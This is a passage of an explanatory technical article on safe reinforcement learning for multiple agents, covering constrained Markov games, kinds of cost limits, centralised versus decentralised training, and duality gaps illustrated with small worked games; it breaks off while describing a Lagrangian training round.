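# Safe Reinforcement Learning for Cooperating and Competing Agents under Centralised and Decentralised Training

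## What does safety mean when several agents learn at once?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses actions based on what it observes. Engineers apply reinforcement learning to robots, traffic signals, power grids and vehicle fleets. These systems must operate safely as well as earn a high reward. For example, a robot must not hit anyone and a power grid must not overload. Safe reinforcement learning adds such requirements to the learning problem.

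When several agents share an environment, whether a safety requirement holds can depend on what all of them do. For example, a careful driver can still be in a crash that another driver causes. Calling a group of learned policies "safe" therefore doesn't specify what counts as a violation, whose actions can cause one, whether the agents have the same objective, or what information each has while it learns and while it acts.

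### One agent with a limit

The standard model of a single agent's task is the Markov decision process, written $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for doing so. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state, and its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

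$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which measures danger or damage, and a limit $d$. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Write $J_c(\pi)$ for the same discounted sum with costs in place of rewards. The task is then to

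$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

with one cost function and one limit for each kind of danger.

Suppose an agent chooses once between a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1, and a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost limit is $d = 0.3$. Always taking the risky action breaks the limit, and never taking it earns nothing. The best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.3, so the agent stays within its limit even though it does the dangerous thing three times in ten. Kushwaha and colleagues note that optimal policies in constrained problems may have to randomise for this reason.

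Many algorithms impose the limit indirectly, by weighting cost with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. The agent maximises $J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$, and the algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the measured cost is above $d$ and lowers it when the cost is below. For a single agent, under mild conditions, the optimal value of this penalised problem at the best $\lambda$ equals the best value attainable within the limit. For a team whose members act separately, the two values can differ, and the difference is called a duality gap.

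### What an average limit lets through

The constraint $J_c(\pi) \le d$ limits the expected cost, which is an average over episodes (complete runs of the task), so the cost of a single episode may exceed $d$.

Suppose a delivery vehicle's policy crashes in 4 of every 100 episodes. A crash costs 20, everything else costs 0, there is no discounting, and the limit is an average cost of 1 per episode. The average is $0.04 \times 20 = 0.8$, so the policy meets the limit. Here is the same policy under four kinds of limit, where $C$ is the total cost of an episode.

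| Kind of limit | Condition | Result for this policy | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 1$ | 0.8 | yes |
| Probability | $\Pr(C \le 1) \ge 0.95$ | 0.96 | yes |
| Worst tenth of episodes | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \le 1$ | 8 | no |
| Every step | no crash in any state visited | 4 crashes in 100 episodes | no |

The probability limit, which Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) list in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, requires the total cost to stay within its bound with at least a stated probability. The vehicle meets this limit at 95 per cent but would fail at 99. The third row uses conditional value at risk, here the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes. The worst ten of a hundred runs contain four crashes and six uneventful trips, so the figure is $80/10 = 8$. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, call a policy tail-safe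 when this figure is within the budget. They test five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, looking for policies whose average cost is within the budget but whose tail cost exceeds it. They point out that standard evaluations report only the mean.

The strictest constraints must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, since exceeding it once can permanently damage the hardware. Designers mostly enforce such constraints with a separate mechanism that corrects or blocks actions, because a penalty on average cost can still allow individual violations.

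The kinds of limit in the table are easy to mix up. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state (which ends the episode) and 0 otherwise, the undiscounted expected cost is exactly the probability of failure, so a limit on expected cost is also a limit on that probability. This no longer holds with discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 100 counts as $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ of a crash, so a policy that crashes at step 100 in every episode would satisfy a limit of 0.4. Limits on the chance of a violation at each step can also mislead, because small chances add up over many steps. If the chance is one in a thousand at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one violation in a thousand steps is 63 per cent.

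Measurements show the same divergence. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two single-agent methods, A-Lag and Safe AD, on simulated tasks. In the Ant task, A-Lag exceeded its budget in 18.4 per cent of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6 per cent. The overshoot averaged over all episodes was about 2.2 for both, because A-Lag exceeded the budget by about 12 in each violating episode and Safe AD by about 6. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag had the lower mean cost but exceeded its budget more often. None of these measures is enough on its own to rank the methods. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) gives separate formulas for the average cost, the share of episodes over the limit, and the average excess in those episodes. Many multi-agent papers report only the average cost, which does not establish how often or by how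 much episodes exceed the limit.

### From one agent to several

The model for several agents is the Markov game. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it with a set of $N$ agents, a common state space $S$, and a separate action set $A_i$ and reward function $r_i$ for each agent $i$. All agents act at the same time. Their choices form a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$, and both the next state, drawn from $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, and every agent's reward $r_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ depend on the whole of it. A constrained Markov game adds cost functions $c_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ and limits $d_i$. In full it is

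$$\big(N,\; S,\; \{A_i\},\; P,\; \{r_i\},\; \{c_i\},\; \{d_i\},\; \gamma\big),$$

and agent $i$ wants a high $J_i(\pi)$ while $J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i$ holds.

The symbol $\pi$ now stands for a joint policy, and joint policies come in two kinds. In a product policy each agent draws its action independently, given the state:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid s).$$

In a correlated policy, a shared signal or a central controller makes the agents' random choices depend on one another, as a traffic light does for drivers. A central controller can use every product policy, as well as joint policies that independent draws cannot reproduce.

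Since $J_{c_i}$ depends on the joint policy, a change in agent 2's policy can push agent 1 over its limit even if agent 1's own policy stays the same. Zhang and colleagues treat the changing environment each agent faces as the others learn as a basic obstacle of the field, because most single-agent convergence proofs assume that the environment is stationary.

How much trouble this causes depends partly on the agents' rewards. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. The best joint policy is then also a Nash equilibrium, a product policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, but a Nash equilibrium need not be the best joint policy. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two agents who each pick A, B or C. Both receive 5 if they match on A, 10 on B and 20 on C, and both lose 20 if they fail to match. All three matches are Nash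 equilibria. When each agent started by choosing A with probability 0.6, two common families of learning methods settled on A, for a reward of 5 instead of 20. Against a partner who plays A with probability 0.6 and splits the rest evenly, A yields $0.6 \times 5 - 0.4 \times 20 = -5$ on average and C yields $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 20 = -12$. Neither agent gains by moving towards C unless the other moves too. A shared reward is therefore not enough to produce coordination, which safe behaviour often needs.

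A potential game is more general. It has one function $\Phi$ of the joint policy that records every agent's gain from changing its own policy:

$$J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$. Every cooperative game qualifies, with the common value as $\Phi$. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) places cooperative problems with individual safety limits in the same class. Some games with different rewards qualify as well. If each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, and no agent affects another's state, then the sum of the agents' values is a potential, because a change by one agent alters only its own term in the sum.

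In a general-sum game, the agents' rewards can be related in any way. The extreme case is the zero-sum game, where the rewards always add up to zero, so with two players, one gains what the other loses. Outside the cooperative case, there is usually no single best joint policy, and a common target is a constrained Nash equilibrium. This is a product policy that satisfies the constraints and from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while still satisfying them. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that most work on multi-agent safety concerns cooperative teams.

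### Whose limit is it, and who can break it?

Rewards and constraints are separate choices. A team with a common goal may have one safety budget or several, and competing agents may share a single constraint.

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) studies a cooperative game with one cost function and one budget for the whole team. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a common reward, but gives each agent its own cost function and threshold. By contrast, *Optimal CO2 storage management considering safety constraints in multi-stakeholder multi-site CCS projects* (2025) models the operators of carbon dioxide storage sites as agents with competing objectives who must all comply with safety regulations.

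An individual constraint, such as a torque limit on a robot's motors, depends on only one agent's behaviour, while a coupled constraint depends on the joint behaviour of several. A constraint can belong to one agent and still be coupled. For example, "Vehicle 1 must not be in a collision" is vehicle 1's own requirement, with its own budget, but vehicle 2 can cause a violation. The agent-wise costs in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* are coupled in this way because each takes the joint action as input. Even a cost that depends only on the state and one agent's action is coupled if other agents can affect the state.

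A constraint can also couple agents that are otherwise independent. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) studies buildings that control their own energy use but share a grid's capacity, and vehicles that plan their own routes but share charging stations. No agent's action changes another's state, and without the capacity limits each agent could solve its problem alone.

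A coupled constraint can be split into one piece per agent if its cost is a sum $\sum_i c_i(s, a_i)$ of terms that each involve one agent's action. Kushwaha and colleagues stress that many constraints, including collision avoidance, depend on joint configurations and cannot be split this way. Zheng and colleagues use the example of three robots that carry one payload past an obstacle. One robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If the payload touches the obstacle and the learning algorithm penalises all three equally, the two that were right to push forward learn to stop, and the team gets stuck.

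Experiments with SafeDiSTL show that limiting the average violation falls far short of guaranteeing safety at every step of each run. SafeDiSTL trains against a limit on the mean violation and assigns blame according to each robot's influence. In a simulated version of the transport task with one obstacle, a method trained for reward alone reached the goal in 75.7 per cent of test episodes, but reached it without touching the obstacle in only 8.8 per cent. SafeDiSTL raised the rate of reaching the goal without contact to 35.6 per cent, and kept the payload clear of the obstacle in 82.0 per cent of episodes. With three obstacles, the payload stayed clear in only 17.4 per cent.

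Constraints that several agents must satisfy at every time step need a different formulation. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) defines each agent's constraints as functions of its local observation. An agent can then check its own constraints without knowing the whole state, as long as its observations contain the information needed to detect danger.

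### Who shares information, and when?

Describing a multi-agent system as "centralised" or "decentralised" involves two choices, which people often combine under one label. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) distinguishes them: whether an agent needs information from other agents to update its policy, and whether it needs outside information to act. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes the three combinations in common use.

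With central training and execution, one learner observes everything and chooses the joint action. The team is in effect a single agent, so single-agent safety methods apply directly. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million. Central execution also needs fast and reliable communication for as long as the system runs. Amato adds that this approach usually makes sense only for cooperative agents, since a central controller requires agreement on what everyone will do.

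Centralised training with decentralised execution is the most common scheme. During training, often in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the true state, the other agents' policies and an estimate of how good each joint action is. During execution, each agent acts only on its own observations and memory. Amato notes that the scheme has no agreed formal definition. He treats information or coordination as centralised if it is available during learning but not during execution.

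Decentralised training and execution assumes the least. Each agent updates from its own data and, in the simplest version, runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm that treats the other agents as part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues distinguish full isolation from the networked case, in which agents exchange messages with their neighbours. Networked learning makes convergence proofs possible, while isolated learners fail to converge in general. Decentralised training and execution suits agents with any mix of goals, and it is the only option for agents without a joint training phase.

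This has two consequences for safety. First, central training does not give the agents a correlated policy. Once they act on their own observations without a common signal, their random choices are independent again, however much information they shared while learning. Second, central training helps a team more than it helps rivals. Zhang and colleagues write that it greatly simplifies the analysis when agents cooperate but does little for agents with different goals, whose aims still conflict however much data they pool.

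### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards?

A safety guarantee may cover only the final policies, or also every policy the agents try during learning. Kushwaha and colleagues note that most theoretical results cover only the final policies. This is because an algorithm that uses a Lagrange multiplier raises it after measuring a cost above the limit, when the violations have already happened. Guarantees during learning typically require additional assumptions, such as a safe starting policy or some knowledge of how the environment behaves.

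Even "safe during learning" usually refers to averages. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. In its single-agent setting, safety during learning means that every policy the algorithm executes has expected cost at most $d$. Its theorem states that all of these policies meet the limit with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ over the randomness of the learning process. With $\delta = 0.05$, that probability is at least 0.9, but single episodes may exceed the limit even when every policy meets it on average. A reader could easily mistake "safe with probability 0.9" for the probability of avoiding a crash.

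When several agents learn at once, an update that is safe given the others' old policies can be unsafe given their new ones. Suppose two buildings share a grid connection with a capacity of 10 units, and each draws 4. Each measures 2 units of spare capacity and raises its consumption by 2. Either change alone would be safe, but together they bring the load to 12. To stay safe while learning, agents must therefore take turns updating, leave a margin or share their planned updates.

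The need for safety during learning also depends on the training scheme. A team that trains in a simulator can crash there repeatedly without physical damage, so only the policies it deploys need to be safe. Agents without a simulator or a central trainer have to learn in the real world, where every violation is real. These agents most need safety during learning, but they have the least shared information to help them achieve it.

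### Two vehicles at a crossing

A small game illustrates most of these differences. Two vehicles arrive at a crossing, and each chooses once, simultaneously, whether to go or wait. A vehicle earns 1 by going and 0 by waiting. If both go, there is a joint cost of 1.

| | Vehicle 2 goes | Vehicle 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle 1 goes** | earnings 1 and 1, cost 1 | earnings 1 and 0, cost 0 |
| **Vehicle 1 waits** | earnings 0 and 1, cost 0 | earnings 0 and 0, cost 0 |

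Each vehicle's reward is the sum of both vehicles' earnings in the cooperative version, and only its own earnings in the version with different goals. The constraint is coupled because the cost occurs only when both vehicles go, so either can prevent it by waiting. Because the cost is always 0 or 1, a limit $d$ on its expected value is a limit on the probability that both go, and $d = 0$ forbids them from both going.

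## What does a team lose when its members act separately?

Suppose the two vehicles at the crossing should each go half the time and never collide. A traffic light can arrange this by using a fair coin toss to decide which vehicle gets green and which gets red. If the vehicles toss their own coins instead, each still goes half the time, but their choices are no longer linked, so both go at once with probability $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$.

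Whether the team loses earnings because of the missing link depends on its objective. If only total earnings count, vehicle 1 can always go and vehicle 2 can always wait. This earns 1 with no collisions, the same as the traffic light. With a limit $d$ on the collision probability, vehicle 1 can still always go while vehicle 2 goes with probability $d$. The total is then $1 + d$, and no central controller can earn more. The loss appears only when the vehicles have to share the turns. For cooperative teams, the duality gap exactly equals this loss.

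### Why one agent has no gap

The proof for a single agent starts with a change of variables. Instead of the policy, consider how often the agent takes each action in each state. The occupation measure of a policy $\pi$ records these frequencies, with later steps discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to 1. The expected reward is then

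$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a),$$

and the expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in $\rho$. The set of occupation measures that one agent can produce is also convex. If two policies have occupation measures $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, some third policy has exactly their average. With finitely many states and actions, that third policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$, where $\rho$ is the average. The constrained problem is therefore a linear programme.

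Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, extend this reasoning to continuous states and actions. They assume bounded rewards and the Slater condition, which for one agent means that some policy meets the limits with room to spare. In their proof, they study how the best attainable reward, $v(d)$, changes with the limit $d$. Averaging the occupation measures of the best policies for two different limits gives a policy with the average of their costs and the average of their rewards. The value of $v$ at the halfway limit is therefore at least the average of its values at the two limits, so $v$ is concave.

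This matters because a Lagrange multiplier acts as the slope of a line. For a multiplier $\lambda$, solving the penalised problem gives the lowest line of slope $\lambda$ that lies on or above every attainable pair of cost and reward. The dual value is the smallest height that any of these lines has at $d$. If the graph of $v$ is concave, one of the lines touches it at $d$, and the gap is zero. If the graph has a dent at $d$, every line passes above it there, and the gap is positive.

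### What independence changes

A team under central control is a single agent with a large action set, so its occupation measures form a convex set too. Agents that act separately can produce only some of them. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out which ones. An occupation measure comes from a product policy exactly when, for every state $s$, joint action $\mathbf{a}$ and agent $i$,

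$$\rho(s,\mathbf{a})\sum_{\mathbf{a}'}\rho(s,\mathbf{a}') = \Big(\sum_{a_i'}\rho(s,a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i})\Big)\Big(\sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}'}\rho(s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}')\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. In words: within each state, the share of time spent on a joint action equals the share in which agent $i$ plays its part, times the share in which the others play theirs. This is just independence, written in terms of frequencies.

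The condition is quadratic in $\rho$, and the average of two solutions may not satisfy it. For example, two agents follow a product policy if both always play action 1, and also if both always play action 2. Under the average of these two policies, both agents play action 1 with probability 1/2, whereas independent agents who each play action 1 half the time would both play it only a quarter of the time.

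Limits and teams are each manageable on their own. A single agent with limits can solve a linear programme. A team without limits always has a deterministic optimal joint policy, which is also a product policy because there are no random choices to coordinate. A team with limits, however, may need to randomise but be unable to coordinate its random choices. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem.

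The same two facts show what the gap means. Write $L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$ for the penalised objective. At any fixed price, the team faces an ordinary cooperative problem without limits, so some deterministic policy is optimal and correlation adds nothing. For correlated policies, single-agent duality applies. Chen and colleagues combine the two steps:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\text{product } \pi} L(\pi,\lambda) \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\text{joint } \pi} L(\pi,\lambda) \;=\; \max_{\substack{\text{joint } \pi\\ J_c(\pi)\le d}} J(\pi).$$

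The dual value is thus the value of the best correlated policy, even if no agent intends to use one. The duality gap, usually written $\Delta$, is the difference between the most the team can earn with a shared signal and the most it can earn without one. The gap is positive if and only if no optimal joint policy is a product policy. At the crossing, when the objective is total earnings, one optimal joint policy is a product policy, so the gap is zero even though the constraint is coupled.

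Larger neural networks don't remove the gap. Paternain and colleagues show that a single agent loses little by representing its policy with a network, provided the network can closely approximate every policy. Separate networks for separate agents can't meet this condition at any size, because the product of their policies can't closely approximate a joint policy that correlates the agents' choices.

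### A team with two actions

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) contains a small example with a positive gap. Two agents share a reward, and each chooses action 1 or action 2 once. The cost is 1 if both choose action 2 and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost must not exceed 1/2.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
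| **Agent 1 plays 1** | reward 3, cost 0 | reward 2, cost 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | reward 2, cost 0 | reward 4, cost 1 |

Suppose the agents play action 2 independently, with probabilities $x$ and $y$. Multiplying out the table gives

$$J = 3 - x - y + 3xy, \qquad J_c = xy \le \tfrac12.$$

For a fixed product $xy$, the reward is highest when $x + y$ is smallest, which happens when $x = y$. If both probabilities equal $p$, the reward is $3 - 2p + 3p^2$. It starts at 3 at $p = 0$, falls to about 2.67 at $p = 1/3$, and returns to 3 only at $p = 2/3$. The best choice is the largest $p$ the limit allows, $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, where the reward is $4.5 - \sqrt2 \approx 3.09$.

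The agents do better if they use a shared fair coin to decide whether both play 1 or both play 2. Their average reward is then $(3+4)/2 = 3.5$ and their average cost is exactly 1/2. No correlated policy within the limit earns more. The gap between coordinated and independent agents is $3.5 - (4.5 - \sqrt2) = \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.41$. In both cases the agents both play 2 half the time, but the independent agents mismatch in about 41 per cent of plays, and each mismatch earns 2 where the coordinated pair would have earned 3.

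Training a central controller and then having each agent copy its own part can lower the team's reward. Under the shared coin, each agent plays action 2 half the time. If the agents do so independently, the reward drops to 2.75 and the cost to 1/4, which is safe but worse than never playing action 2.

Changing the limit shows the dent in the graph.

| Limit on expected cost | Best product policy | Best correlated policy | Loss |
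|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| 4/9 | 3 | 3.44 | 0.44 |
| 1/2 | 3.09 | 3.5 | 0.41 |
| 3/4 | 3.52 | 3.75 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The correlated team's reward rises linearly with the limit. The independent team gains nothing from a higher limit until it passes 4/9, because agents that each take a small risk independently mostly produce mismatches. The loss from acting independently therefore depends on the limit. Here it is zero at both ends of the range, where a deterministic policy is optimal, and largest in the middle.

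### No price leads to the best product policy

Primal-dual methods alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier. Alatur and colleagues explain that these methods are appealing for potential games because subtracting $\lambda c$ from every agent's reward leaves a potential game without constraints, for which good algorithms already exist.

In the two-action game, the penalised objective is $3 + \lambda/2$ for "always 1" and $4 - \lambda/2$ for "always 2". The larger of the two is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, where both equal 3.5, so $\lambda = 1$ solves the dual problem. When $\lambda < 1$, the team prefers "always 2", which has an expected cost of 1, twice the limit. When $\lambda > 1$, it prefers "always 1", which is safe but earns only 3. At $\lambda = 1$, the two policies tie, and a solver may return either. Alatur and colleagues conclude that solving the dual problem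 does not guarantee a safe policy.

A single agent can run into a similar tie. For the earlier agent with one risky and one safe action and a limit of 0.3, the two actions are equally good at a penalty weight of 1. "Always risky" is then optimal for the penalised problem although it breaks the limit, but so is the correct policy, which takes the risk with probability 0.3. In the team's problem, even a perfect optimiser with a perfectly tuned weight would never choose the best product policy. That policy uses up its limit exactly, so its penalised objective is about 3.09 at every weight, and some other policy always scores at least 3.5.

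### What averaging over rounds guarantees

When the Lagrange multiplier changes in small steps, a primal-dual method on this game ends up alternating between two policies. While the team plays "always 2", the cost exceeds the limit and the multiplier rises. Once it passes 1, the team switches to "always 1" and the multiplier falls again. Papers often state their guarantees for an average over the policies from successive rounds, which are called iterates.

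One such guarantee needs no duality at all. With step size $\beta$, the price follows $\lambda_{t+1} = \max(0,\, \lambda_t + \beta(c_t - d))$, where $c_t$ is the expected cost in round $t$. Hence $c_t - d \le (\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_t)/\beta$. Adding this up over $T$ rounds from $\lambda_0 = 0$ gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t - d \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_T}{\beta T}.$$

If the Lagrange multiplier stays bounded and $\beta T$ grows, the average cost over all rounds ends up within the limit, whether or not there is a gap. The inequality bounds only the average, and in the two-action game half of the iterates exceed the limit by 1/2.

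What the team gets at deployment depends on how it uses the iterates.

| What the team deploys | Reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The last iterate, if it is "always 1" | 3 | 0 |
| The last iterate, if it is "always 2" | 4 | 1 |
| One iterate, drawn jointly for each episode | 3.5 | 1/2 |
| One iterate per agent, drawn separately | 2.75 | 1/4 |

The joint draw achieves the dual value because it is a correlated policy. It meets the safety limit only on average over draws, so a team that draws once and keeps the result permanently has a 50% chance of always running at twice the limit.

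Separate draws lower the cost here, but they can also raise it. Suppose the iterates at the crossing alternate between "vehicle 1 goes, vehicle 2 waits" and the reverse. Every iterate is free of collisions, but if each vehicle draws its iterate separately, they collide a quarter of the time. They collide just as often if each vehicle averages its own action probabilities over the iterates.

Chen and colleagues state that, for a single iterate drawn at random, the expected shortfall in safety times the largest Lagrange multiplier the algorithm allows is at most $2\Delta$ plus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. They are right that the method may converge to a policy that violates the safety constraints, but the bound fails on the example they use to prove that duality gaps exist.

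In that example, two agents earn 1 at every step in which their actions match, with a discount factor of 1/2. One safety score counts the steps in which both play 0, and another counts those in which both play 1. The discounted total of each must be at least 1/8. A correlated team can match at every step and satisfy both requirements, for a value of 2. The best product policies earn 5/4, so $\Delta = 3/4$. When Chen and colleagues ran the primal-dual method, it alternated between "both always 0" and "both always 1". Each of these scores zero on one of the two safety scores, so every iterate was unsafe, missing one requirement by 1/8.

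Independent fair coins meet both requirements with a margin of 3/8. With that margin, the theorem's formula gives a maximum multiplier of about 14.7. The weighted shortfall is then $14.7/8 \approx 1.83$ in every round, which exceeds the limit of $2\Delta = 1.5$ that the bound approaches as training continues. The error is in the appendix, where the proof uses a new comparison multiplier for each round, although the inequality it relies on holds only for one fixed multiplier. With a fixed multiplier, the argument limits the shortfall of the average. This is weaker than limiting the average shortfall, because a very safe round can make up for an unsafe one.

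The reward guarantee in the same theorem also needs careful reading, because it compares the iterates with the best safe product policy. In this example the iterates earn a higher reward than that policy, 2 against 5/4, because they are unsafe throughout. Both groups of researchers therefore also propose methods without multipliers. Chen and colleagues propose a decentralised algorithm that works directly on whichever limit the team is breaking, and Alatur and colleagues propose coordinate ascent, in which one agent changes its policy at a time.

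### Does partial observation change the result?

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, report the opposite result for a more general class of problems. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, agents see observations instead of the full state. Their theorem gives a zero duality gap for cooperative teams with countably many observations, finitely many actions and bounded safety costs. They stress that each agent randomises independently, with no common randomness.

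The two-action game is a counterexample to this. If the agents play it once and then move to a state where nothing further happens, the game becomes a discounted problem that satisfies all the assumptions, including the Slater condition, and its gap is still 0.41.

The trouble lies in which policies the proof mixes. Khan and Subramanian let each agent draw a complete policy at the start from its own distribution and then follow it. They show correctly that such separate draws add nothing new, because ordinary independent randomisation can reproduce them. They then apply a minimax theorem, which needs a convex set of policies and a penalised objective that is convex on it (they minimise costs, so convex takes the place of concave). Each requirement holds under a different kind of averaging:

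- If each agent averages its own probabilities, the set is convex but the objective is not. Halfway between "always 1" and "always 2" lie the independent fair coins, which earn 2.75 where the argument needs at least 3.5.
- If the whole team mixes two joint policies with one coin, the objective is linear, but the mixture is no longer a set of separate draws.

The theorem does hold if the team may draw its policies jointly. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025) shows that mixtures the agents draw independently have the same occupation measures as ordinary decentralised policies. If the agents draw jointly and observations are finite, the mixtures instead have the same occupation measures as the policies of a coordinator, an imaginary controller that sees only the information all agents share and tells each one how to respond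 to its private observations. The paper offers these equivalences as a basis for duality results.

Joint drawing requires much less than central control. The agents need one shared random number per episode, which they could store before deployment, and no messages while they act. They could also use a random event that all of them observe. In the two-action game, this shared randomness is enough to recover the whole 0.41.

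The distinction affects practice because Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, base a primal-dual scheme for centralised training and decentralised execution on the same theorem. They warn that, even at the optimal Lagrange multiplier, a policy that solves the penalised problem may break the constraints, but they add that the solutions always include an optimal policy for the constrained problem. This second claim is false for the two-action game when the agents have no shared randomness.

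### Does a stronger Slater condition close the gap?

Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, try to rescue the multiplier with a stricter assumption. The usual Slater condition asks for one joint policy with room to spare. Theirs asks that every agent can create that room alone, whatever the others do. For each agent $i$ and all policies $\pi_{-i}$ of the others, there must be a policy $\tilde\pi_i$ with

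$$J_c(\tilde\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \le d - u$$

for some $u > 0$. They claim that the gap is then zero for potential games with a shared constraint.

The two-action game satisfies this condition with $u = 1/2$, since either agent can bring the cost to 0 by always playing action 1. It is a potential game, and its gap is $\sqrt2 - 1$.

The explanation is in how Feng and colleagues define the dual problem. They write it as a minimum over $\lambda \ge 0$ of a maximum over $\pi \in \Pi$, where $\Pi$ is the set of joint policies that already meet the limit. On that set, $d - J_c(\pi)$ is never negative, so a positive $\lambda$ cannot lower the penalised objective, and the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$. The dual problem then coincides with the original one, and both have the value 3.09 in the two-action game. This equality holds without a Slater condition, but it does not help find a policy.

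Their algorithm uses a different maximisation. In each round, it solves the priced game over all product policies, including those that break the limit, as the price is meant to allow. That dual problem has a value of 3.5, and the gap remains. The proof also asserts that the team's achievable distributions over states and actions form a convex set. Feng and colleagues adapt this step from work by Chen, Ma and Zhou on correlated equilibria, where agents may share a signal. The step fails for product policies, which a Nash equilibrium requires.

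The same problem affects the algorithm's guarantee. Feng and colleagues bound the expected excess cost of a randomly drawn iterate by a quantity that tends to zero with exact solutions and long training. But in the two-action game, if the solver always returns the better equilibrium of the priced game, the iterates alternate between "always 1" and "always 2" as before, and the expected excess cost stays at 1/4 however long training lasts.

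Their procedure for checking the stronger condition is still useful. For each agent, it sets up a two-player game over cost alone, in which the agent tries to keep the cost low and all the others, acting as one opponent, try to raise it. If the cost at the solution is below the limit by more than the solver's error, the agent has a policy that keeps the team within its limit whatever the others do. In the two-action game, that policy is "always 1".

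## How does centralised training keep a team within a cost limit?

Despite the duality gap, most methods for cooperative teams use a Lagrange multiplier, usually with centralised training in a simulator and decentralised execution.

### One training round

A typical training round has four steps. First, the agents run their current policies for a batch of episodes. Each agent acts on its own observations, and the simulator records the states, joint actions, rewards and costs.

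Second, the algorithm updates two neural networks called critics. The reward critic $V_R(s)$ estimates the total discounted reward still to come from state $s$, and the cost critic $V_C(s)$ does the same for cost. Both take the full state as input, which makes the training centralised. The algorithm compares these estimates with what followed an action to calculate two advantages. The reward advantage $A^R$ is how much more reward the action led to than the critic estimated, and the cost advantage $A^C$ is the same for cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two have the same form, but training should favour high reward advantages and low cost advantages.

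Third, the algorithm combines the two and updates the policies:

$$A^\lambda = A^R - \lambda A^C.$$

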